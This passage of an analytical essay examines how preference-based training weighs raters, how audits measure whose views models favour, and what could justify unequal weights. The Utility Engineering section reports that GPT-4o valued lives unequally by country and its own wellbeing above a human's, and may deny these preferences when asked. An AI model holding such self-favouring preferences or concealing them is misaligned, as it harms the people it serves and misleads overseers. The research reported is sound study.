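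Economists usually measure the strength of a preference in money. Whitfill and Slocum asked five raters how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs, and told them to imagine a fixed budget for all the prompts. The raters said that this took only 6–10% longer than choosing the better response. A model trained on these amounts predicted the amounts for new pairs with a mean squared error 56% lower than that of a model trained on choices alone. The comparison favours the first model, which was trained to predict the amounts, but it does show that the amounts contain information that choices don't.

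The method is limited for comparing people because no money changed hands, and Whitfill and Slocum divided each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation to put them on a common scale. This scaling removes the differences in overall stakes that an audit of weights would look for. It is reasonable for their purpose, since they wanted to learn one developer's preferences and say explicitly that they were not combining different people's. Without the scaling, richer raters would tend to count more.

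Real payments can at least separate strong preferences from consistent choices. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), people choose between options that come with payments, and each person's precision multiplies the payment as well as the utility. Suppose someone in the minority could have B, or A plus a payment worth 3 units. If the utility gap is 6 and the precision is 1, that person still chooses B 95% of the time. If the gap is 3 and the precision is 2, the payment exactly offsets the gap, and the person chooses each option half the time. The test measures what the gap is worth to that person in money, but not whether a dollar matters equally to everyone.

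### Choosing a unit is choosing the weights

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, precisely define a common unit of utility. They look for a change to the outcome that anyone can define without knowing people's preferences and that everyone considers an improvement. People's utilities share a unit if they can be written so that making this change once always adds exactly 1, for every person and from every starting point. An extra dollar meets this condition if the value of money doesn't depend on how much one has.

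More than one change can pass this test. Suppose people choose among lotteries and follow expected utility theory. If the unit is a small shift in probability from the worst prize to the best, adding up the utilities gives the same ranking as range normalization. Other shifts in probability give weighted sums with different weights. If the unit is instead a proportional move away from the worst prize, the sum gives the same ranking as the Nash rule, which multiplies people's gains over the worst outcome. Caradonna and Raines prove that when preferences are varied enough, these methods and mixtures of them are the only possibilities. They don't claim that any of these units measures happiness.

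On this account, the table's rows for A and B describe the same model in different units. Implied weights of 9.4% and 32.8% can both be correct, but neither is very informative until the auditor states the unit.

Even amounts of money may lack a common unit. Caradonna and Raines give an example with three households and two taxes that raise the same revenue. When they measure utility in a unit that scales up everything a household consumes by the same proportion, the first tax does less harm (a total loss of 0.65, compared with 0.88). When they add up the households' losses in money at a common set of reference prices, the second tax appears less harmful (1.31, compared with 1.55). They show that the money calculation does not correspond to any common unit.

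Their theory isn't about language models, but it suggests that a developer would have to find a change that every rater regards as an improvement. A lower chance that the assistant fails to answer might be one. The developer could offer each rater a choice between their less preferred response for certain and a gamble between their preferred response and no answer. The highest risk of no answer that a rater accepts would measure how strongly they prefer one response to the other. This would still count a failed answer as an equal loss for everyone, which someone who relies on the assistant at work could reasonably dispute.

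### What anonymous comparisons leave out

So far, the auditor has known who made each comparison. Without that, even a perfect unit wouldn't help. Suppose every rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with a precision of 1, and consider two populations:

- 80% of people prefer A by 1 unit, and 20% prefer B by 6.
- Everyone prefers A by 0.345 units.

In both populations, A wins 58.5% of pooled comparisons. The average gain from A is −0.4 in the first and +0.345 in the second, so the better response is B in the first and A in the second. A developer who sees only anonymous choices can't tell which population produced them, however many comparisons they collect. No algorithm can therefore always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous data. Shirali and colleagues extend this result to any continuous model of choice with at least two responses and two types of rater.

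What would tell the two populations apart? Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that asking people the same question twice is enough to measure lasting disagreement. Code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and let $\tau$ be the variance between raters in their average answer. Then

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two random raters disagree with each other and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one rater gives two different answers. Two random raters disagree 48.5% of the time in both populations. In the first, a rater asked twice gives different answers only 31.6% of the time, because the minority almost never wavers. In the second, raters contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. The formula assumes that the second answer doesn't depend on the first, so raters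 who remember what they said would make disagreement look more lasting than it is.

Many raters may also have no preference and choose only because the form requires it. Up to 83% of all answers could be such coin tosses and still give A its 58.5%, if the remaining 17% were all for A. Repeating questions doesn't reveal this, but letting raters abstain does. Saravanan and colleagues prove that using both methods identifies the average direction of preference, the lasting disagreement and the share of answers given without a preference. They have tested this only on simulated data.

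Comparisons of different responses can also help if the developer knows that they came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of such comparisons to estimate how much utility gaps vary between people, which allows an approximate correction. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related result showing that identifying the mix of rater types requires rankings of three or more responses. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time for InstructGPT. The original rankings therefore contained some of the missing information, which is lost when a dataset stores them as separate, unlabelled pairs.

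### When no weights fit

Sometimes the procedure fails because no set of non-negative weights comes close to the scores. Suppose patients prefer detailed medical answers to brief ones by 3 units and mild jokes to sharp ones by 1, while comedians prefer brief medical answers by 1 and sharp jokes by 3. If the comedians rate all the medical prompts and the patients rate all the jokes, the reward model learns to favour brief medical answers and mild jokes.

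Let $w$ be the comedians' weight. Brief medical answers are the best choice only if $w \ge 3(1-w)$, so $w$ must be at least 3/4. Mild jokes are the best choice only if $1-w \ge 3w$, so $w$ can be at most 1/4. No weight satisfies both conditions, because each group gets what it prefers on the subject it cares less about. With detailed medical answers and sharp jokes instead, each group would gain 3 units on the subject it cares more about and lose 1 on the other.

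If a reward model's scores are not a non-negative weighted sum of the groups' utilities, some change in how often the language model gives each response would leave every group at least as well off but lower the average score. This follows from Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. Training on those scores would therefore discourage a change that makes no group worse off. Negative weights in tax theory similarly indicate that some reform could make everyone better off.

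Unlike the weights themselves, this test doesn't need a common unit across groups. If the auditor doubles all the patients' utilities, their fitted weight halves and the model fits equally well. The test does require each group's own utility gaps to be comparable across prompts, so the problem of the spelling mistake and the medical advice remains. But each group can answer that question for itself, because it concerns only the group's own priorities.

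Pooled training can produce such scores when different people rate different prompts, as the patients and comedians did. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that by controlling who rates each query, a developer can make pooled training reproduce any weighted average of the raters' utilities. The developer can also produce scores that match no weighted average, because the gap on each query only has to lie between the smallest and largest gaps among the raters. If both groups had rated both subjects equally, detailed medical answers and sharp jokes would each have won 61% of the comparisons.

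A reward model may also be too simple to represent what people want. If its score can only rise or fall steadily with the length of a summary, and every rater prefers medium summaries to both short and long ones, the model must still rank either short or long above medium. Ge, Halpern and colleagues showed in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that, when scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, Bradley–Terry training can overrule a unanimous preference even if one of those scores would respect it.

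Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured how often reward models reverse unanimous preferences in real rankings. They drew 500 groups at a time from data in which the five people in each group each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic under discussion. A linear Bradley–Terry reward model reversed 2.24% of the pairs on which all five people agreed. No non-negative weights on the five rankings could justify such a reversal, because any weighted sum of utilities puts a unanimous favourite ahead. A method that penalises reversals directly reduced the figure to 0.44% with the same features, so most of the reversals came from the way Bradley–Terry training fits the scores.

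These were linear models on top of a fixed text encoder, and a full-sized reward model can represent much more. Agreement among five people also doesn't prove that everyone affected would agree. Still, a developer who keeps rater identities could run this check without estimating any utilities. The check would find only some of the waste, because the patients and comedians disagree about every pair.

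A good fit with non-negative weights, however, is little evidence that a reward model is fair. A model that copied one rater would pass this test, with a weight of one on that rater and zero on all the others. Ruling out such a model requires a view about which weights are acceptable and a unit in which to state them.

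## Whose views and interests do trained models favour in practice?

Researchers who audit trained models usually measure something simpler than a welfare weight. Some compare a model's scores or answers with the opinions of different groups. Others ask a model to choose between people, such as which of two groups to save, and look for a pattern in its choices. The two methods can give different results, since a model could share nurses' opinions on every survey question and still put them last in a queue for treatment.

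### Whose opinions do the scores match?

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, audited seven open reward models from 2023. Each one scored every possible answer to a survey question, and Elle turned the scores into shares that add up to one:

$$p(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

Here $r(q,c)$ is the score for answer $c$ to question $q$. Elle then compared these shares with the proportion of a group's members who gave each answer. The alignment score is 1 if the two match exactly and 0 if they are as far apart as possible.

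Some of the data came from PRISM, in which a diverse set of people rated their conversations with chatbots. Alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.732 for one reward model to 0.930 for another, and it varied more between models than between groups. The rest came from Pew surveys of Americans, with 493 questions and 60 demographic groups. The order in which the reward models matched these groups was fairly similar, with an average rank correlation between models of 0.67 (1 would mean identical orders). Agreement between models was strong for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), weaker for education (0.42), and almost absent for citizenship (0.05). The best-matched people tended to live in the South and have less formal education, while people with more extreme political views ranked low.

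The metric itself may produce part of this agreement. If a reward model gives both answers to a yes-or-no question the same score, its alignment is 0.95 with a group that splits 55–45 but only 0.70 with a group that splits 80–20, whatever the question is about. Groups whose members disagree with one another will therefore rank high for every reward model with small score gaps. The absolute figures also depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score would turn a reward model's 60–40 split into 69–31 and change its alignment, although it would still favour the same answers.

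Elle also tried adding a description of a demographic group to each question, to see if the scores would move towards that group's opinions. The effects were small, and most reward models matched the groups better without the description.

In a larger study, *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) put questions from the European Social Survey to ten chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. They asked each question 20 times, took the most common answer, and compared it with the answers of 50,116 people in 30 countries. On a question with five options, an answer one step away from the model's lowers a person's agreement with the model by 0.2 points.

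The largest gap in agreement with the models was between countries. Swedes scored 0.09 points higher than Bulgarians, or a little under half a step per question on a five-option scale. Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims, and the people most comfortable with their household income scored 0.039 higher than the least comfortable. Women scored less than 0.01 higher than men.

Richer and better-educated Europeans therefore matched the models better, which is roughly the opposite of what Elle found for Americans. The studies differ in their countries, questions, models and metrics, so it's hard to say which difference explains the conflict. But the conflict is a good reason to distrust any general claim that AI shares the opinions of the rich or the poor. Wightman and colleagues found that the main patterns in their results weren't explained by some groups giving more extreme answers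 than others.

They also compared how much country and social background matter. Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in people's agreement scores, depending on the model, at least as much as 15 background characteristics combined. Giving every country's sample the same mix of backgrounds barely changed the gaps between countries. A developer who balanced raters by age, income and education but hired them all in one country could therefore miss much of the disagreement. For most models, however, country mattered much less on 21 questions about abstract personal values.

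A model can closely match a group's opinions even if that group's feedback had little weight in training. If two groups hold the same opinions, a model trained only on feedback from one will match both. Similarly, a poor match does not prove that a group's feedback had little weight. The survey includes questions about gender equality and gay rights, which most of the models either refused to answer or answered in favour of equal rights. Wightman and colleagues suggest that this may account for some of the gap in how closely the models match religious and non-religious people. Developers could produce such a gap with a written policy, even if religious raters had supplied half the comparisons.

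### Unstable answers limit what weights can do

Matching raters more closely also requires them to have reasonably stable views. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings that the same person had given to nearly identical material on a 100-point scale. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% of pairs in PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful requests. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to a reworded version.

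Most answers were more consistent than this. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, 71% of the ratings were within 15 points of each other. Choosing between two responses may also be easier than placing one on a scale, so the comparisons developers use in training could be more reliable than these ratings.

Still, a higher data weight amplifies a group's errors along with its preferences. If a small group supplies 100 comparisons on some topic and its members choose at random, their vote share will typically differ from 50% by about 5 percentage points. Multiplying their data weight by ten makes that error count ten times as much in the loss, and only more comparisons would reduce the error itself.

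Weighting raters by their consistency could make a model stricter. In PluriHarms, the more consistent raters judged content to be more harmful, with a correlation of 0.65 between consistency and average harm rating. An audit of the raters' demographic mix would probably miss this effect, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and ideological traits hardly predicted who was consistent.

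### Trading lives against lives

Opinion surveys can't show whom a model would favour if it had to choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by giving models pairs of outcomes and asking which they would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question with the options in both orders, then fitted a utility to every outcome using a relative of the Bradley–Terry model:

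$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\big((m_x - m_y)/s\big), \qquad s^2 = v_x + v_y$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, $m$ is an outcome's average utility, and $v$ is the variance of its utility from one answer to the next. Larger models made more consistent choices. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model chose $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $x$.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of people in different countries and fitted a curve for each country $X$:

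$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

where $N$ is the number of lives. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives at which their utilities are equal. If both countries have the same $a$, the number of American lives that equals one Japanese life is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{b_{\text{Japan}} - b_{\text{US}}}{a}\right)$$

For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, this number was about 10. In its choices, the model also valued American lives below Chinese ones, Chinese lives below Pakistani ones, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. GPT-4o may deny these preferences when asked directly.

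This looks like a ratio of welfare weights, with a life as the common unit that comparisons of chatbot responses lack, but the exponential makes its size hard to interpret. A rate of 10 means only that GPT-4o's preference for one country over the other is as strong as its preference for saving ten people over one in the same country. If its choices had responded half as strongly to the number of lives, the same preference between countries would have produced a rate of 100, so an extreme exchange rate can reflect either strong favouritism or weak sensitivity to numbers.

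The answer format also affects the results. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reported that the finding did not replicate when they included an option for indifference. Models often decline to take sides when they can. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models and found that between 48% and 100% of their answers were "equal preference" or "depends".

The preferences GPT-4o shows in forced choices at least partly reflect something already in the model. If it picked at random whenever it was indifferent, its choices would average out to even splits and equal exchange rates, so a stable tilt of ten to one must have another cause. That cause could be a weak association that decides the answer only because nothing else does, or a stronger preference that safety training has taught the model to avoid stating. Offering a neutral option doesn't distinguish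 between these, and a system that has to put two patients in order can't choose it.

### How far the choices move

If exchange rates were fixed properties of a model, they should stay much the same whatever task the model is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million decisions from five models, which made the same kinds of choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task.

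The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. Saving a life, for instance, still ranked above receiving money. The details changed much more: about 61% of outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two settings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another. (This ratio is not the number of lives that Mazeika and colleagues calculated, so it doesn't show how far the rate of 10 would move.)

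When Trhlik and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rank countries on traits such as culture and democracy, changing the task produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing. The prompt without a task, which earlier studies had treated as neutral, moved all five models towards favouring richer countries, relative to each model's own average.

A single sentence can greatly change a model's choices if it takes a side. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two groups to save, such as five young people or six old ones. They then added a cue in favour of one group, or the same cue in favour of the other. The cues moved choices by 15 percentage points on average, while repeating the experiment moved them by about one. In an extreme case from a test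 of stereotypes, a sentence about whom a thoughtful assistant would favour moved the rate of one choice from 47% to 2% or 95%, depending on which side it took.

Mirrored cues also exposed differences that a plain test would miss. In 44% of the life-saving cases in which a model had seemed neutral, it was significantly easier to push towards one group than the other. In about 18% of the significant effects, a cue favouring one group led the model to save the other more often, so it is risky to correct a bias by adding an instruction to the prompt without testing the result.

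Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether a model's measured preferences affect what it does when it isn't choosing between outcomes. They first fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks and promised that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others.

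AI judges that didn't know about the promises preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the model to do well raised the corresponding figure to 76.8%, so the tasks left room for better work. This is decent evidence that the measured preferences don't act as general motives. But a model makes choices much like those in the tests when it recommends a charity or decides the order of a waiting list. Zhou and Ackerman mention an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which models' donation advice followed their measured preferences.

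### Kidneys, treasure and waiting time

Some audits use decisions closer to those people might delegate to a model. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared models with people on choices between patients. When one patient was better placed on every criterion and over 90% of people chose that patient, the models did too. When the criteria conflicted, which is when welfare weights affect the choice, the models often went against the human majority.

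In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models the same problems that 150 people had faced, in which four pirates divide ten items of treasure. Each person or model played one pirate and said whether its share was acceptable or it wanted to swap. In the cases the researchers compared, people who saw only their own share answered "acceptable" 80% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, did so 33% of the time. When a swap would benefit both sides, the models took it more than 80% of the time and people less than half the time. But a substantial fraction of people made swaps that helped someone else at their own expense, which most of the models never did.

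The model was judging its own share, so the results don't show whom it would favour among other people. They matter for an assistant that negotiates on someone's behalf. It might turn down a deal its user would have accepted, or refuse a concession its user would gladly have made. The larger reasoning models' judgements were no closer to people's than those of the smaller ones.

Comparing the prices that models put on people's time seems a simpler test of whose interests they favour. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) introduced a way to find the price a model puts on inconvenience by offering it a series of payments and seeing where its answer changes from no to yes. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) used this method to find the smallest payment five models would accept on behalf of users in 193 countries for a one-hour delay to an appointment. The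 average was \$12.20 for European countries and \$7.50 for African ones. The price was highest for Europe in all five models.

For two of the models, average income explained more than 80% of the differences between countries. For the others it explained between 24% and 39%, and small changes in the prompt could erase the pattern. With one wording, Mistral Large 3 gave every country \$25, the highest amount on offer.

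A lower price for African users' time may not treat them worse. One of the models, GLM-5.2, accepted about \$6.30 for a European's time and \$1.10 for an African's. With logarithmic utility, these payments would be worth the same to both people if the European spent 5.7 times as much as the African, so the prices could be consistent with equal welfare weights. But an assistant that used these prices to choose between delaying a European and delaying an African would always delay the African, because it would count dollars equally instead of gains in utility. He and colleagues take no position on which prices would be fair.

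### Are the raters responsible?

None of these audits varied who did the rating, so a skewed result can't be attributed to unequal rater weights. Reward models inherit much from their base language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. One developer had trained two of these reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

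Among ten leading reward models, those built on Llama scored words about achievement and independence higher, while those built on Gemma scored words about relationships higher. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying language models, including the versions that had only been pretrained.

They then trained their own pairs of reward models, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even then, both still differed from reward models built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. One-word answers are an unusual test, and these were small models, but the results show that two reward models can differ in their values even if each rater's data has the same weight in both.

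This makes it harder to recover weights from scores. In the benefits-form example, pooled votes produced a gap of 0.51 in favour of the plain response, and the newcomers' implied weight was 0.30. If a leftover preference from pretraining reduced the gap to 0.20, the same calculation would give an implied weight of 0.24. An auditor might conclude that the raters had been unfair to newcomers, although no votes or data weights had changed.

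Mazeika and colleagues also suspect pretraining, because models from different developers make more similar choices as they get larger, and their pretraining data overlap. That is plausible, but developers may also hire similar raters and write similar guidelines. Raters probably see very few comparisons between lives in different countries, so GPT-4o's exchange rates between those lives must largely generalise from something else.

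A factorial experiment, which changes several possible causes in every combination, could separate them:

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The language model underneath | All comparisons and training settings |
| Rater weights | Each group's data weight | The prompts, the responses and the language model |
| Written instructions | The guidelines for raters, or the principles for an AI judge | The raters or judge, and the pairs they compare |
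| Wording and setting of the test | The audit prompts, including cues and neutral options | The trained model |

Two versions of each of the first three causes give eight combinations. Training each combination three times from different random starting points would show how much results vary by chance, and would take 24 runs. Testing the audit prompts requires no further training, because researchers can try all of them on every finished model.

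Suppose that doubling the weight of a minority's data raised its favourite response by 0.3 points whichever language model was used, while changing the language model moved it by 0.1. The raters would then influence that response more than the language model did. If the doubling worked with one language model and not the other, no single figure could describe the raters' influence. Shuffling the group labels before doubling the weights would be a useful control. If the shift still appeared, it would come from the reweighting itself, not from the minority's preferences.

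Christian and colleagues have in effect done what the first row describes, with different amounts and sources of data. The other rows need records of who made each comparison and under which instructions, and the developers of commercial models are best placed to keep them. More easily, those developers could also audit a model after every stage of its training. A bias present before preference-based fine-tuning can't have originated with the raters in that stage, though they may have strengthened it or failed to remove it.

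## What could justify counting some people more than others?

An audit can show that a model favours one group, but calling that unfair requires a view about how much each group should count. The natural starting point is to count everyone equally. The economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem is the best-known argument for adding up people's utilities, but it supports a weighted sum without establishing that the weights should be equal.

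### Harsanyi's theorem

A language model gives different responses with different probabilities, so choosing how it behaves means choosing a lottery over responses. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem has three premises:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- The overall ranking, which Harsanyi thought of as society's, also follows expected utility.
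- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the overall ranking treats them as equally good.

It follows that the overall ranking has the form

$$W = \sum_i w_i\,u_i + \text{constant}$$

If the overall ranking also favours any lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody, the weights can all be positive.

An example shows where the sum comes from. Suppose response A gives one reader 4 units of utility and another reader nothing, B does the reverse, and C gives each of them 2. A model that tosses a coin between A and B gives both readers 2 units on average, so both are indifferent between that model and one that always gives C. The overall ranking must therefore rate C and the coin toss as equally good, which means

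$$W(C) = \tfrac{1}{2}W(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}W(B)$$

A weighted sum satisfies this equation whatever the weights are. The function $G(u) = -e^{-u}$ gives extra weight to the worse off and violates the equation, because it rates C above the average of A and B. Anyone who prefers C because it leaves nobody with nothing has to reject one of the premises, usually the second. Under that premise, if A and B are equally good, a coin toss between them is no better than always giving A. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is fairer, since it gives both people a chance.

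Wojtowicz and colleagues cite the theorem to justify considering only weighted sums of raters' utilities. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) adds that the conclusion holds approximately when the premises nearly hold. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that each person's weight must be the same in every situation, and that the theorem can fail when preferences depend on people's own estimates of probability. Raters' preferences often depend on such estimates, and two raters may prefer the same answer for reasons that can't both be true. Their agreement is then poor evidence that the answer will benefit them both.

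*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that the weights in the theorem "may be arbitrarily chosen", so a sum that gives one person 99% of the weight satisfies every premise. Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights, which *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* traces to 1953. He argued that if you had an equal chance of being anyone in society, with their tastes and circumstances, you would choose the outcome with the highest average utility. Finding that outcome requires a common unit for different people's utilities.

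Additional assumptions can provide a common unit for comparing people's preferences. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) require that swapping two people's preferences makes no difference to the result, and they limit how far other options can affect a comparison. They prove that the planner must then use range normalization, which sets each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1, and add up the results with equal weights.

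One example is a choice between two plans for five kindergarten children. Under the first, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If each child's preferences are scaled from 0 to 1 across only these two plans, the preferred plan scores 1 and the other scores 0, so the extra toys win by 4 to 1. If the scale also covers imaginable outcomes in which each of the other four dies, one more toy adds almost nothing to their scores and the cure wins. A rater's comparison of two responses also covers only two options, and giving raters equal weight on that narrow scale amounts to a majority vote.

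### Equal what?

Suppose a developer has to choose between brief and detailed answers to questions about medicines. A fifth of the population has a chronic illness, and each of them gains 5 units from detailed answers. Everyone else gains 1 unit from brief ones. The developer has ten raters. Six have a chronic illness and make 50 comparisons each, while the other four make 200 each. For simplicity, everyone always chooses the style they prefer.

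| What counts equally | Share in favour of detailed answers | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Each comparison | 300 of 1,100 (27%) | Brief |
| Each rater | 6 of 10 (60%) | Detailed |
| Each member of the population | 1 of 5 (20%) | Brief |
| Each unit of utility | 1.0 of 1.8 units per person (56%) | Detailed |

Pooled training gives each comparison equal weight. To count members of the population equally, it would have to give each healthy rater six times as much total weight as each ill one, because ill people are overrepresented among the raters. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* starts from the idea that each individual's opinion should have equal weight, and notes that many political theorists see this as the defining feature of democracy. A utilitarian would instead count units of utility equally. Both views can claim to treat people as equals, but they give different answers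 here.

### What raters are for

Whether the ten raters should resemble the population at all depends on why the developer is asking them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, who can extend the developer's own judgement to cases it has no time to decide, supply evidence, or exercise authority over how the model behaves. Whom the developer should recruit also depends on whether the evidence is about facts or about what the public thinks.

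| Role | Who should rate | Need for expertise | How to treat a minority that disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgement | People who judge as the developer would | They need to know what the developer wants | As noise |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | High | As possible evidence of something others missed |
| Evidence about public views | A representative sample | None | As part of the result, in proportion to its size |
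| Authority | A random or representative sample | None | As people with a claim to influence, perhaps beyond their numbers |

InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off for applicants. If that is the aim, an unrepresentative panel is not a defect. Anthropic's early raters interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and the company didn't filter them for agreement, so Coyne classes them as a source of evidence. Jury learning is an example of authority. It is a 2022 method in which the developer chooses which groups determine a classifier's verdicts, and in what proportions.

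Authority is the hardest role to establish. Nobody elected the raters, so Coyne thinks any authority they have must come from being a fair sample of the public and from the developer's agreement to be bound by their judgments. Removing raters who disagree with the developer would undermine that authority. A company that described its raters as representatives of the public but overruled them at will would appear to share responsibility for the model's behaviour while still controlling it.

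Coyne recommends a separate process for each kind of question. Pharmacists could judge whether a dose is correct, the developer could choose the tone, and a representative panel could decide how the model should handle political controversies. Coyne acknowledges that someone must still decide how much each process should count when they conflict.

One formula shows how these roles relate to welfare weights. Suppose the developer wants the response $y$ that maximises

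$$\sum_i g_i\;\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(y) \mid \text{feedback}\big]$$

The sum covers everyone the response affects, whether or not they rated anything. Here $g_i$ is person $i$'s welfare weight, and the expectation is the developer's best estimate of how much that person gains, given all the feedback. Raters who supply evidence improve this estimate, and raters with authority can also help decide $g_i$. The reasons for counting some people more than others apply to different parts of the formula, and confusing them can lead to counting the same thing twice.

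### A greater stake

The philosopher Brighouse and the economist Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. On this view, equal votes are right in a general election because everyone's stakes are roughly comparable, and everyone with a stake should have some power. In the medicines example, giving each ill person five votes and everyone else one would make detailed answers win by 1.0 to 0.8, the same result as adding up utilities.

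This is a reason for unequal data weights but not for unequal welfare weights, because $u_i$ already includes the stake. Multiplying an ill person's 5 units by a further 5 would count the illness twice. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that minority raters might count for more on text that affects their group, which makes sense if the suggestion is about data weights. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't allow a group's welfare weight to change from topic to topic, but the group's data weight can change to make up for comparisons that understate how much it has at stake.

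Comparisons don't show how much people have at stake, and strength of feeling is a poor substitute. A football fan may care more about how a chatbot describes a rival club than a patient cares about side effects. A developer could instead rely on things that other people can check, such as whether a wrong answer could cost someone their health or their benefits. This misses some real differences in how much people care, but the fan wouldn't get more influence by expressing stronger feelings. Philosophers who accept weighted votes still disagree about the criterion. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby see serious objections to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's criterion and defend one based on personal autonomy.

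### Greater need

Need is a reason to give one person's gain more weight than another person's equal gain. If a plain answer helps two people equally, but one of them is much worse off in life, many would say that person's gain matters more.

Harsanyi's theorem is the main theoretical obstacle, since it rules out weights that fall as a person's utility rises. Someone who gives priority to the worse off can reply, as Diamond did, that society doesn't have to rank lotteries by expected utility. Sher's condition for consistent tax policy doesn't involve risk, and it allows such priority. One could also attach the extra weight to a fixed characteristic, such as a disadvantaged childhood, which both theorems allow.

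A more practical objection is that there may be cheaper ways to help poor users. If changing a model's answers cost rich users \$10 for every \$1 poor users gained, then on Hendren's US estimates, taxing the rich and giving the money to the poor would be better for both. But a developer can't levy taxes, and a government that could compensate poor users may never do it. The objection is therefore strongest against very large weights, and it has little force when a plainer answer takes only a few seconds of other users' time.

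### Knowledge

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely to be right at the outset, and raters make independent errors. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that the most accurate way to combine their votes is to give each rater the weight

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the rater is right. An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a layperson who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The expert should outvote five laypeople but not six.

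A majority vote of 101 such laypeople would do better still, getting the right answer about 98% of the time, an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, caution that real voters rarely meet the theorem's conditions. Raters who have read the same websites will make the same mistakes, and if most raters are more likely to be wrong than right, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Experts can also become more accurate as a group by voting among themselves.

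The strongest objection to weighting by knowledge is that it can give experts extra influence over questions outside their expertise. A pharmacist knows which dose is dangerous but has no special insight into how much drowsiness a patient should put up with for less pain, a question that may have no factual answer. Developers can address this by splitting the question, as Coyne proposes, and giving pharmacists extra weight only on the factual part. But many comparisons mix factual and non-factual questions, so developers would have to change what they usually ask raters.

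### Past exclusion

Members of a group can sometimes foresee harms to it that outsiders miss. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that what people can know depends partly on their social position, to argue that in such cases a panel should be diverse even if this makes it less representative. Leaving a group out of judgements about these harms may also wrong its members by treating them as though they had nothing to contribute, a wrong that philosophers call epistemic injustice.

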